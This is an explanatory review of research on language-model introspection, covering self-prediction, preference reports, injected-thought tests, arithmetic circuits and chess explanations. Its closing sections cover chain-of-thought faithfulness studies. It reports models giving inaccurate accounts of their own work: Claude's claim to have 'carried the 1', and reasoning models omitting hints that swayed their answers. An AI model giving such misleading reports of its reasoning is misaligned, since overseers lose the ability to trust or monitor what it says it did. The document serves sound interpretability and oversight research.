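| Reported and estimated weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reported and estimated weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports by the original, untrained model and the trained model's estimated weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row rules out common sense as the explanation for the trained models' success. A model with no knowledge of its own weights could still say that buyers like high ceilings, which would be the nearest equivalent to an expert's textbook answer. But the weights were random, so common sense was almost useless, and the trained models did much better than it would have allowed. They also could not have inferred their weights from choices in the same conversation, because there weren't any.

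A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights. This rises to 55% after the extra training. The true agreement is probably somewhat higher, since 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result in studies of people is a correlation of about 0.80.

For the extra training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The models also got better at reporting preferences they had not been trained to have. When they chose for 100 new characters, based only on what they already assumed such a character would like, the correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of this gain may have come from learning how to use the scale.

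This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can report a rule stored in its weights. Plunkett and colleagues avoid saying how it does so. Fine-tuning on the choices might have stored a description of Macbeth's tastes as a side effect, and the model might simply retrieve that description.

### Predicting oneself better than another model can

Privileged access is the ability to describe oneself better than an outside observer with the same evidence could. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *Looking Inward*, using a second language model as the outside observer.

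Binder and colleagues asked models to predict their own answers in imaginary situations. A model might be given the number sequence "1, 4, 6" and asked whether it would continue the sequence with an odd or an even number. The researchers could check the prediction by running the model on the sequence itself, without letting it write out any reasoning first. Before training, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 facts about its own answers and tested it on kinds of task not included in the training.

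The control was a second model trained on the same number and mix of facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one model being generally better at prediction. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy about itself.

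The models also learned to predict the probabilities of their different answers, although the training facts included only the most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Asked for the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On one such task, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7. A second model trained to predict Llama had an error of 21.3.

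In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model received no new facts about itself. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

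The ability was narrow. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points over an outside model. No model could predict features of a long answer, such as the name of the main character in a story it would write. The advantage also disappeared when models predicted whether a hint or an "Are you sure?" from the user would sway the answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. This failure matters more than the others because users would want a model to report what sways it.

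Binder and colleagues suspect that the models succeed by simulation. A model asked for the second letter of its answer to a question about a mountain may begin to compute "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why models fail when the answer is long. Stuart Dreyfus's drivers had only a description of the road, but a model gets almost the same text in the imagined prompt as in the real one. Simulation can therefore let a model report accurately what it would answer, but it doesn't explain the steps behind that answer.

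### Grammar and the problem of similar models

Song and colleagues think the test is too easy when the outside observer differs from Llama as much as GPT-4o does. Suppose a woman from Glasgow and a man from Texas say which sentences sound natural to people in general. Her answers will match her own speech better than his will, even if she has no special insight into herself, because she learned what sounds natural in the place where she learned to speak. A fair test would compare her with someone who grew up nearby.

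Song and colleagues looked for such neighbours among 21 openly available models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. Some pairs differed only in their random starting point. The researchers did no fine-tuning, and measured each model's grammar in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that a model gives to two nearly identical sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

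The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. If the model assigns "The keys are on the table" twenty times the probability of "The keys is on the table", the difference is ln 20, or about 3.0. The other measure comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities of its two possible replies. If the model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should match its own direct measure better than they match that of a very similar model.

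On 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed, a model's replies correlated no more strongly with its own direct measure than with that of a nearly identical model, and the correlation never exceeded 0.25. Four further sets of 1,000 questions about the next word in a text gave the same result. Once the researchers allowed for how similar the models were, a model's replies matched its own direct measure slightly less well than expected.

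The models' answers about English grammar were mostly correct, so the questions hadn't confused them. But these answers were a poor guide to which sentence the models were more likely to produce. This resembles the textbook prediction, though there is no sign that the models once followed the accepted rules and later stopped.

The two findings are compatible. Binder and colleagues found an advantage for short answers after training, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training on small differences in probability. In Binder and colleagues' experiment with changed behaviour, the predictions fitted the new version of GPT-4o better than the old one, even though the two are similar models. This comes close to the control that Song and colleagues want. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might pass their test. For now, the evidence suggests that training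 can produce privileged access for simple questions, rather than that models generally have it.

### The reality check of May 2026

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that privileged access is not enough for real introspection. They think something inside the model must also represent another of its internal states, rather than merely react to it. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Like a thermostat, this program would not be monitoring itself, even if its reports were nearly always right.

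They re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had computed a label for each sentence from Llama's activations, then asked Llama to predict the labels of new sentences from examples. The sentences described actions such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her. Success appeared to require access to the activations.

Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that saw only the network's initial representation of the words. For one type of label, the classifiers did at least as well as Llama. For another type, the researchers broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label. Someone who had only the sentences could therefore have matched Llama's success.

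In the other experiment, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude sometimes did, and rarely reported one when there was none. Singh and colleagues repeated this with openly available models and added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When they offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

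This suggests that the models were reacting to something unusual, whatever its source. It is weaker evidence about Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic has access to the model Lindsey tested.

Singh and colleagues discuss the experiments of Binder and Plunkett but did not rerun them. They accept that Binder and colleagues found privileged access, but object that simulating an answer is ordinary computation with one more step. They call Plunkett and colleagues' result the most carefully controlled positive finding in the field, but add that the model may be retrieving a stored fact. They also point out that the model's access is privileged only compared with an observer who sees one conversation. An observer who collected thousands of choices could estimate the weights, as the researchers did. *Privileged self-access matters for introspection in AI* (2025), another paper by Song with a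 partly different team, addresses this by requiring a model to be more reliable than any method open to an outsider that takes no more computation.

How much these objections matter depends on the purpose of the self-report. The second requirement is important for finding out whether models have anything like self-awareness. A bank that wants to know how a model weighs savings against income could rely on a stored description, provided it is accurate. But later training could change the model's decisions without updating that description, much as the cricket batters held on to a rule that no longer matched their eye movements.

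### Explanations of chess moves

Chess was the Dreyfus brothers' favourite example, and researchers have begun to test how language models explain their chess moves. Nobody knows the true rule behind such a move, so researchers use a weaker test. If an explanation contains the considerations that favoured a move, a reader who has the board and the explanation should be able to work out the move.

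Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had GPT-4.1-mini choose a move in each of 200 endgame puzzles and explain it. Parfenova deleted every direct mention of the move from the explanations, and a model then tried to recover the move in a separate run. When GPT-4.1-mini read its own explanations, it recovered 38% to 40% of the moves. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B recovered less than 10%. GPT-4.1-mini's success is thus weak evidence that the explanations were informative, since it might choose the same move again from the board alone.

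A smaller test on 50 puzzles measured what the explanations added:

| What the reader sees | Llama-3.3-70B recovers the move | Qwen3-32B recovers the move |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and explanation, with mentions of the move deleted | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Most of the useful information in the explanations was the name of the move. Without it, they helped so little that the difference could be due to chance. But both readers play chess badly and often failed to name any move, so a stronger player might have learned more from the same explanations.

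Parfenova also checked whether explanations used the standard vocabulary for each type of ending, such as "passed pawn" or "opposition". In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini's moves could be recovered from 55% of explanations that used these terms and 26% of those that did not. The moves explained with these terms were hardly more likely to be correct, at 14% compared with 11%. In rook endings, such moves were again easier to recover, but slightly less likely to be correct. The terms made an explanation fit its move better, but they were not evidence that the model had used textbook reasoning to choose the move.

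The Dreyfus predictions are about experts, and GPT-4.1-mini is far from being one. A better subject is QUEEN, which Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) describe in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They built it by joining a small language model to a chess network that plays extremely well but produces no words. QUEEN reached an estimated rating of 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster in fast online games. The researchers judged its explanations by the strength of the recommended moves, by QUEEN's performance on puzzles, and by whether another language model found the prose coherent. None of these measures compares an explanation with how QUEEN chose the move.

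QUEEN's training gives a reason to make that comparison. In each round, QUEEN analysed the positions that would follow its best candidate moves and combined the analyses into one explanation of why a move was better than the others. It then trained to write that explanation directly, without analysing the later positions one by one. The finished system may therefore describe a comparison of moves that an earlier version made but it no longer makes. In the example Bhaskar and colleagues print, QUEEN names the move before it gives the reasons, so the written reasons can't have helped it pick the move. Parfenova's method could measure how well the explanations fit the moves, but it could not show whether QUEEN still compares the moves internally.

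### What the answers alone cannot settle

The experimenter in these tests knows which rule produced the training examples, but the model may follow a different one. Plunkett and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's weights by fitting an equation to its choices. In Quine's terms, this can show only that the equation fits the choices, not that it guides them. GPT-4o might instead compare each new pair of condos with the pairs it saw in training and pick the condo that looks more like Macbeth's earlier choices, as Hu and colleagues' models seemed to do with sums. If so, the statement "I give ceiling height a weight of −40" would predict GPT-4o's choices well but misdescribe how it makes them.

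The source of the report is just as hard to identify. A model could arrive at −40 by drawing on whatever drives its choices, by retrieving a stored description, or by simulating a few choices and inferring the weight from them. If all three methods give the same number, asking more questions about condos would not show which one the model used.

An intervention might show whether a model's report comes from the process that makes its choices. Sherburn and colleagues propose checking whether a model uses the same activations to label a string and to state the rule. With Macbeth's condos, a researcher could go further by finding and weakening the activations that make GPT-4o avoid high ceilings. If the model then chose high ceilings more often but still reported a weight of −40, the report would be coming from a different process. If the reported weight also moved towards zero, the report and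 the choices would share at least part of their cause.

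## Comparing a model's explanation with its internal computation in arithmetic

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's self-report with the computation behind its answer. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59, and also asked the model how it had got the answer.

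### How the model reached 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along separate paths at the same time. One path estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. Another path finds only the last digit, using a stored pattern that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

Neither result would be enough alone, because a total near 92 could be 90 or 94, and a total ending in 5 could be 15 or 85. But 95 is the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92, so an estimate off by three is good enough. The estimate also determines whether the answer falls in the eighties or the nineties, as carrying does in the school method.

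The last-digit pattern is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. They also found it in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36.

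### The model's report, clause by clause

The researchers had the model answer the sum in one word and then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" Its reply described the method that schools teach. The researchers also checked that the model used the same features in this conversation as when given the sum alone.

The reply begins "I added the ones (6+9=15)". This clause matches the trace most closely, since the model does handle the last digits separately. The model looks up the result, but that isn't a reason to call the clause false, because many people also know 6 + 9 by heart. However, the trace shows only a total ending in 5. The ten in fifteen, which a person would carry, doesn't appear on this path.

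The model's explanation includes the step "carried the 1," but the diagram of its computation shows nothing that takes a one from the last-digit path and adds it to the tens.

The next step in the model's explanation is "added the tens (3+5+1=9)". The digits 3 and 5 affect the estimate because they largely determine the size of the two numbers. But the model estimates with whole numbers, and it treats 59 as about 60, which has no 5 in it. The explanation also puts the tens after the ones, but the paths run in parallel. Only the last clause, "resulting in 95", is entirely right.

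The reply leaves out both the estimate and the step that combines it with the last digit. Anyone who believed the reply would think the 9 in 95 came from adding three single digits.

The model's explanation is behaviourally faithful wherever the model adds correctly, even though it describes the mechanism incorrectly. The school method gives 95, and it agrees with the model on every other sum that the model gets right. The two methods should produce different mistakes, though. Someone who forgets to carry gets a total that is ten too low, and only on sums that need a carry. A poor estimate can also cause errors in sums that need no carry. For 32 + 43, an estimate of 81 and a last digit of 5 would give 85 instead of 75. Researchers could look for such mistakes without examining the model's activations.

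### How researchers trace and test a path

A model's neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of Claude's layers of neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They usually labelled a feature by reading the texts that activate it. For addition, they could be more thorough by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

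To trace an answer, the researchers work backwards from it and calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to the others. They discard the weak connections and group similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to the answer. The graph describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. They test it by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

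When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in 36 + 59, the model confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit and giving the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so this interpretation isn't entirely reliable. Suppressing the 6-and-9 pattern spread the model's guesses over a range of about five, as if it had only an estimate left. In the *Polymer* citation, the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 pattern with one for two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

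The researchers acknowledge that the method has serious limits. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The second network reproduces Claude's activations imperfectly, and the graph marks the difference as unexplained error. The network also copies Claude's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, so the graph doesn't show why the information goes where it does. Some of the tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because the way the researchers edit features guarantees certain effects on other features. They therefore rely most on changes in Claude's answers.

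These limits matter more for the missing carry than for the paths the researchers found. The interventions are good evidence that the last-digit features exist and affect the answer, but no comparable test shows that a carry is absent. Claude might compute one in activations that the second network fails to reproduce, or through a connection the researchers discarded as weak.

### Learning to add and learning to explain

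Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has no "metacognitive" insight into how it adds. They attribute this to its training, in which it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in the data but learned to add by developing internal circuits that nobody designed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference.

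The same kind of training adjusts a model's weights for adding and for explaining how it added, but the text it has to match is different in each case. Any internal method that gives the right number will let the model predict "95" after "36+59=". When it predicts the words of an explanation, it has to match what people write, and people write about carrying.

Put this way, the argument explains why the report need not match the computation, but it doesn't show that they will differ. If a model happens to work as people do, an explanation imitated from them will be accurate. Lindsey and colleagues describe a likely example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, its activations represent Texas along the way, and when the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and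 the capital of Texas is Austin" would therefore be largely accurate, though the model also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

The argument also doesn't rule out reports that draw on something other than imitation. Plunkett and colleagues' models had no human descriptions of Macbeth's randomly assigned preferences to copy, but they still reported the weights of those preferences fairly accurately.

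A better test would check whether the model's explanation imitates human writing or reflects its own computation. If the model merely repeats what people write about sums, it should still describe carrying when a researcher has disabled its last-digit path and supplied the answer. It should also give much the same account of how a calculator got 95. Neither result would be surprising, but the single exchange that Lindsey and colleagues report doesn't test either prediction.

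The model may also be treating "How did you get that?" as a request for a way to check the answer, and the school method is a good reply to that. A teacher who already knew that 36 + 59 is 95 might say "I carried the one" to help a pupil. The model's words are still false as a report, but under this explanation they wouldn't show that it tried to report its own computation and failed. Asking it to choose between "I carried" and "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit" would remove some of this ambiguity.

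### Small rules and rotating dials

Other researchers have found that language models add in ways that don't resemble the school method, though they disagree on how best to describe those ways. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They replaced activations from one sum with activations from another to find the neurons that mattered most. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's performance.

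Many of these neurons behaved like small rules. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range more likely as answers. For 226 − 68, this narrows the range of answers but doesn't single out 158, the correct one. Other neurons responded when a number was even or when a result left a certain remainder after division. Many such neurons each made 158 slightly more likely, and their combined effect produced the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

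Nikankin and colleagues then disabled the neurons for one type of rule at a time. On calculations to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other calculations. They acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognise. They also counted a neuron as following a rule even when the overlap between the two was well short of perfect.

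Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama3.1-8B. They started from how the models represent numbers. A number $a$ corresponds to a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

$$B(a) = \left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

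Each circle works like a dial that completes a turn every $T$ numbers. To add two numbers, the model combines their positions on each dial, much as Nanda and colleagues' network did for clock arithmetic. For 36 + 59 the dials would read as follows:

| Numbers per turn | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Combined position | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The total is odd |
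| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The total is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The total ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The total is 95 |

On the ten-number dial, adding 6 and 9 makes one and a half turns. A person would carry the full turn as a one, but this dial does not record it, and the tens digit comes independently from the hundred-number dial. If that dial can be read only roughly, the faster dials determine the exact number.

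To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and inserted the helix position of a number from another sum. This raised the score of the other sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the full activations. They could not find how the model turns the positions of two numbers into the position of their total, but they suspect it uses trigonometric identities. They also allow that models may use other methods alongside the helix, especially Llama3.1-8B, where the evidence for the helix was weaker.

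The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every total ending in 5 is a small rule in one account and part of the ten-number dial in the other. The estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku also looks like a slow dial, and the last digit like a fast one. But Anthropic's team also found features for totals that begin with particular digits, and these don't fit the dial description well. Neither account includes a step in which the model carries a one.

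### What later studies found

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, showed that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month is six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers inserted activations from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. For month questions the model had answered wrongly, the same method recovered the correct total 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then picked the wrong month.

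Researchers traced most of the addition at one layer to 28 neurons, which fall into groups that track numbers on different repeating cycles. Disabling these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in that layer cut it only to 86%. Two of the 28 distinguish odd totals from even ones, and without them the model confused the right answer with the numbers next to it.

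The experiment did not ask Llama-3.1-8B to explain its answers about months, but it suggests which explanations would be accurate. "I counted forward from August" would be wrong, while "August is month eight, and eight plus six is fourteen" would be right about the intermediate step. Adding "then I subtracted twelve" would go beyond the evidence, because Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. The model also did surprisingly badly when asked directly for remainders after division by 12.

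This is a 2026 study of a 2024 model, and the researchers warn that other models may work differently. Evidence from Llama-3.1-8B or Claude 3.5 Haiku can't show how the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable, do addition.

### Small networks that do carry

Transformers can learn the school method of addition. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to add three-digit numbers. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. The second identifies where to carry a one, and its final block of neurons then adds the carried one.

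Kruthoff disabled this final block and looked at sums in which only the ones column passes ten, as in 036 + 059. The tens digit was then right only 10% of the time and one too small the other 90%, so the network would typically answer 085 instead of 095. If an intact network of this kind could describe its procedure, "I carried the 1" would be accurate.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, studied larger sums, in which one carry can set off another. They trained 46 networks from scratch on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, with extra examples of these chains, and most made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. Because the networks write the answer from left to right, they need to know about a carry before they have written the digits that cause it. They solve this by sorting each pair of digits $d$ and $d'$ into one of three classes:

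$$\text{carry}(d,d') = \begin{cases} \text{no} & \text{if } d+d' \le 8 \\ \text{yes} & \text{if } d+d' \ge 10 \\ \text{undecided} & \text{if } d+d' = 9 \end{cases}$$

A column whose digits add up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the tens and hundreds both add up to 9. The ones add up to 13, so they carry into the tens, which then carry into the hundreds, and the total is 1003. In the networks they examined most closely, Quirke and colleagues changed only the carry that determines the result in such a case, and only the digit that depended on it changed.

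These networks received each digit separately and were trained on little besides arithmetic. Quirke and colleagues' training also included the hardest carries. Llama3-8B processes a number such as 347 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that processes single digits might work differently. Kruthoff found only "suggestive evidence" of carrying in three language models with 7 billion weights each.

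A language model that writes totals digit by digit from left to right has to anticipate carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that such models look one digit ahead. In 36 + 59, this is enough to detect that 6 + 9 passes ten and that the answer should start with 9. It isn't enough for the first digit of 147 + 255, because the tens add up to 9 and whether the answer starts with 3 or 4 depends on the ones. "I carried the 1" would reasonably describe such a model's work on the first sum, so the report's accuracy depends on which model gives it.

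### Whether carrying is a fair summary

A defender of Claude's reply could say that it is accurate at a coarser level. People don't describe their neurons when they explain a sum, and a description can be true without mentioning every part. The researchers' own account, of an estimate and a last digit, also leaves out a path of medium precision that appears in their fuller diagram of 36 + 59. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly notes that "the addition circuit" sounds like one mechanism but covers several parallel computations that give a clear answer only together.

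In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found partly separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, which supports the defence. In one example, they ran a model on 347 + 231 (578) but gave its ones group the activations from 261 + 512 (773), and the answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, changing the ones group produced the intended change in 51% of sums, and changing the tens group did so in 33%. "I added the ones, then the tens" might therefore be a fair summary of what these models do, except for the order implied by "then".

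It would still not justify the model's claim that it "carried the 1". In their main tests, Baeumel and colleagues used only sums without carries, so that the columns would not affect each other. They report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms, but a carry also requires the ones column to affect the tens column.

A coarse description can leave out details, but the steps it names must correspond to something in the model's computation. Carrying implies that the last digits help determine the tens digit. The interventions on Claude don't show whether they do. Changing 6 + 9 into 9 + 9 turned 95 into 98, but both pairs add up to more than ten, so a model that carries would also have given 98. The change from 1995 to 1998 is inconclusive for the same reason.

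A more informative experiment would replace the 6-and-9 pattern with one for numbers ending in 1 and 2, which add to 3 without a carry. If Claude carries, its answer should fall to 83, because the tens would be 3 + 5. If the tens digit comes from the estimate, the answer should be 93, the number ending in 3 that is nearest to 92. Until someone runs a test like this, "I added the ones" should be judged partly correct and "carried the 1" probably false, though the evidence is a diagram that may be incomplete.

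### What a mismatch can prove

Even if the reply is false, the model may have had access to its own computation when it wrote the reply. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced the answer "95", but they don't report tracing how it produced the explanation. The computation behind the explanation might have used the estimate without the explanation mentioning it, just as Eftekharizadeh's models might have used the expert's opinion without naming it.

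Eftekharizadeh proposes a standard of evidence for such cases. Researchers often infer that an explanation draws on some fact when a few components account for most of an effect, when activations copied from the answer change the explanation, or when they can read the fact from the activations. Each result could arise without the fact mattering. The components may be important for writing any text, and almost any foreign activations may disturb an explanation. The researcher therefore needs a control that resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about the fact. The evidence is the difference between their effects:

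$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(\text{real intervention}) - \Delta(\text{control})$$

The control depends on the intervention. If the researcher copied activations, the control could be activations from a run in which the expert named another option. The researcher should also choose where to intervene before seeing which places give good results, and measure the actual size of each edit. Eftekharizadeh applied these rules to a fourth model, and the model passed on one measure. That pass is hard to interpret because the real and control edits differed in size, and because changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer.

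The standard is hard to apply to 36 + 59 because the digits and the answer are in the conversation, so the model can write "6+9=15" without drawing on its earlier computation. The estimate makes a better test because it isn't in the conversation. A researcher could strengthen the features for "a total near 92" while the model explains itself, and measure whether words such as "roughly" or "about" become more likely. An equally large edit built from scrambled labels would be the control. If only the real edit had an effect, the model would have some access to the estimate when explaining itself, even if it still wrote about carrying.

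The reply therefore still fails by this standard. If a trace of how the model computed the answer is correct, it is enough to show that a report of the procedure is inaccurate. Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that the model lacks insight into its method, but this requires evidence about the explanation itself, which they don't provide.

### How far the case fits the textbook prediction

Claude's reply looks like what the Dreyfus brothers expected from an expert. The model adds well, and when asked for its method, it describes the one beginners learn. The trace suggests that it doesn't use this method to add. The case is at least as good an example as the cricket batters of a stated rule that differs from the one used, because researchers could examine the computation directly.

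But the prediction is also that the rules *no longer* guide the expert, and nothing suggests that Claude once added by carrying. Nikankin and colleagues looked for an earlier method in copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, starting with the first that did arithmetic well. The small rules already accounted for most of the model's accuracy in that copy, and more of the rules found in the final model appeared gradually. Disabling 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero in every copy they examined. Pythia might have used a different method before the first of these copies, and Claude may have developed differently. Still, the only direct evidence is against a model learning the school method and then outgrowing it.

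The computation isn't much like holistic discrimination either, because Claude splits the sum into separate features and combines them. The 6-and-9 pattern works more like one of Herbert Simon's chunks. So the case supports the prediction about what a skilled performer will say, but not the Dreyfus explanation of why. It is also only one model's answer to one question about one sum. Researchers could test the explanation by taking copies of a model saved at many points in training, asking each copy how it adds, and using interventions to check whether it carries. The results would support the Dreyfus account if the early copies carried, the later ones didn't, and all of them said they carried.

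## Tests of written reasoning: whether the stated steps do the work

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 to 36 + 59, and only afterward wrote that it had carried a one. If a model instead writes "6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1" before it adds the tens, it can read the 1 from its own text and add it to 3 and 5, even if its activations held no carry before then. Writing "carry 1" would then be a step in the addition as well as a description of it.

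A language model can use the steps it writes to reach its answer, much as people use the figures they write down in long multiplication. An expert's recollection, such as a golfer's description of her last putt, comes too late to affect the performance. However, a model may also write steps that it doesn't use, or use information that it doesn't write down, and readers can't detect either from the text alone.

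To check whether written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, select the questions where it changes the model's answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it. To check whether the steps affect the answer, they cut the reasoning short, alter it or hide part of it, and see whether the answer changes. Reasoning can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the steps might fully determine the answer, but the model may have chosen them to reach a result the user suggested, without mentioning the suggestion.

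### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues swayed models' answers to BIG-Bench Hard questions but did not appear in the written reasoning. Eftekharizadeh used a planted expert to apply the same idea to explanations given after the answer.

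*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, tested reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write at length before answering. The study added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Young (2026) recounts the results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

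Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints attributed that answer to sources such as a Stanford professor, the model itself in an earlier conversation, or a stolen answer key. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times after hints given in words. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A looser method accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the remaining cases to three other models.

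| Model | Correct without a hint | Acknowledges the hint (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledges the hint (looser method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90.9% | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 73.3% | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 87.0% | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.8% | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.6% | 68.3% | 98.9% |
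| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 72.5% | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 72.4% | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 67.7% | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 71.8% | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the rate was 97.3% by the looser method and 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half the cases their reasoning did not present the opinion as a basis for the answer. Written reasoning can therefore describe the prompt accurately and still misdescribe what decided the answer.

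These rates don't show that models improved after 2025. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of hints in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's, probably in part because Young worded the hints more explicitly and used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The table also leaves out the strongest commercial models, which such hints influence less, as Mayne and colleagues noted.

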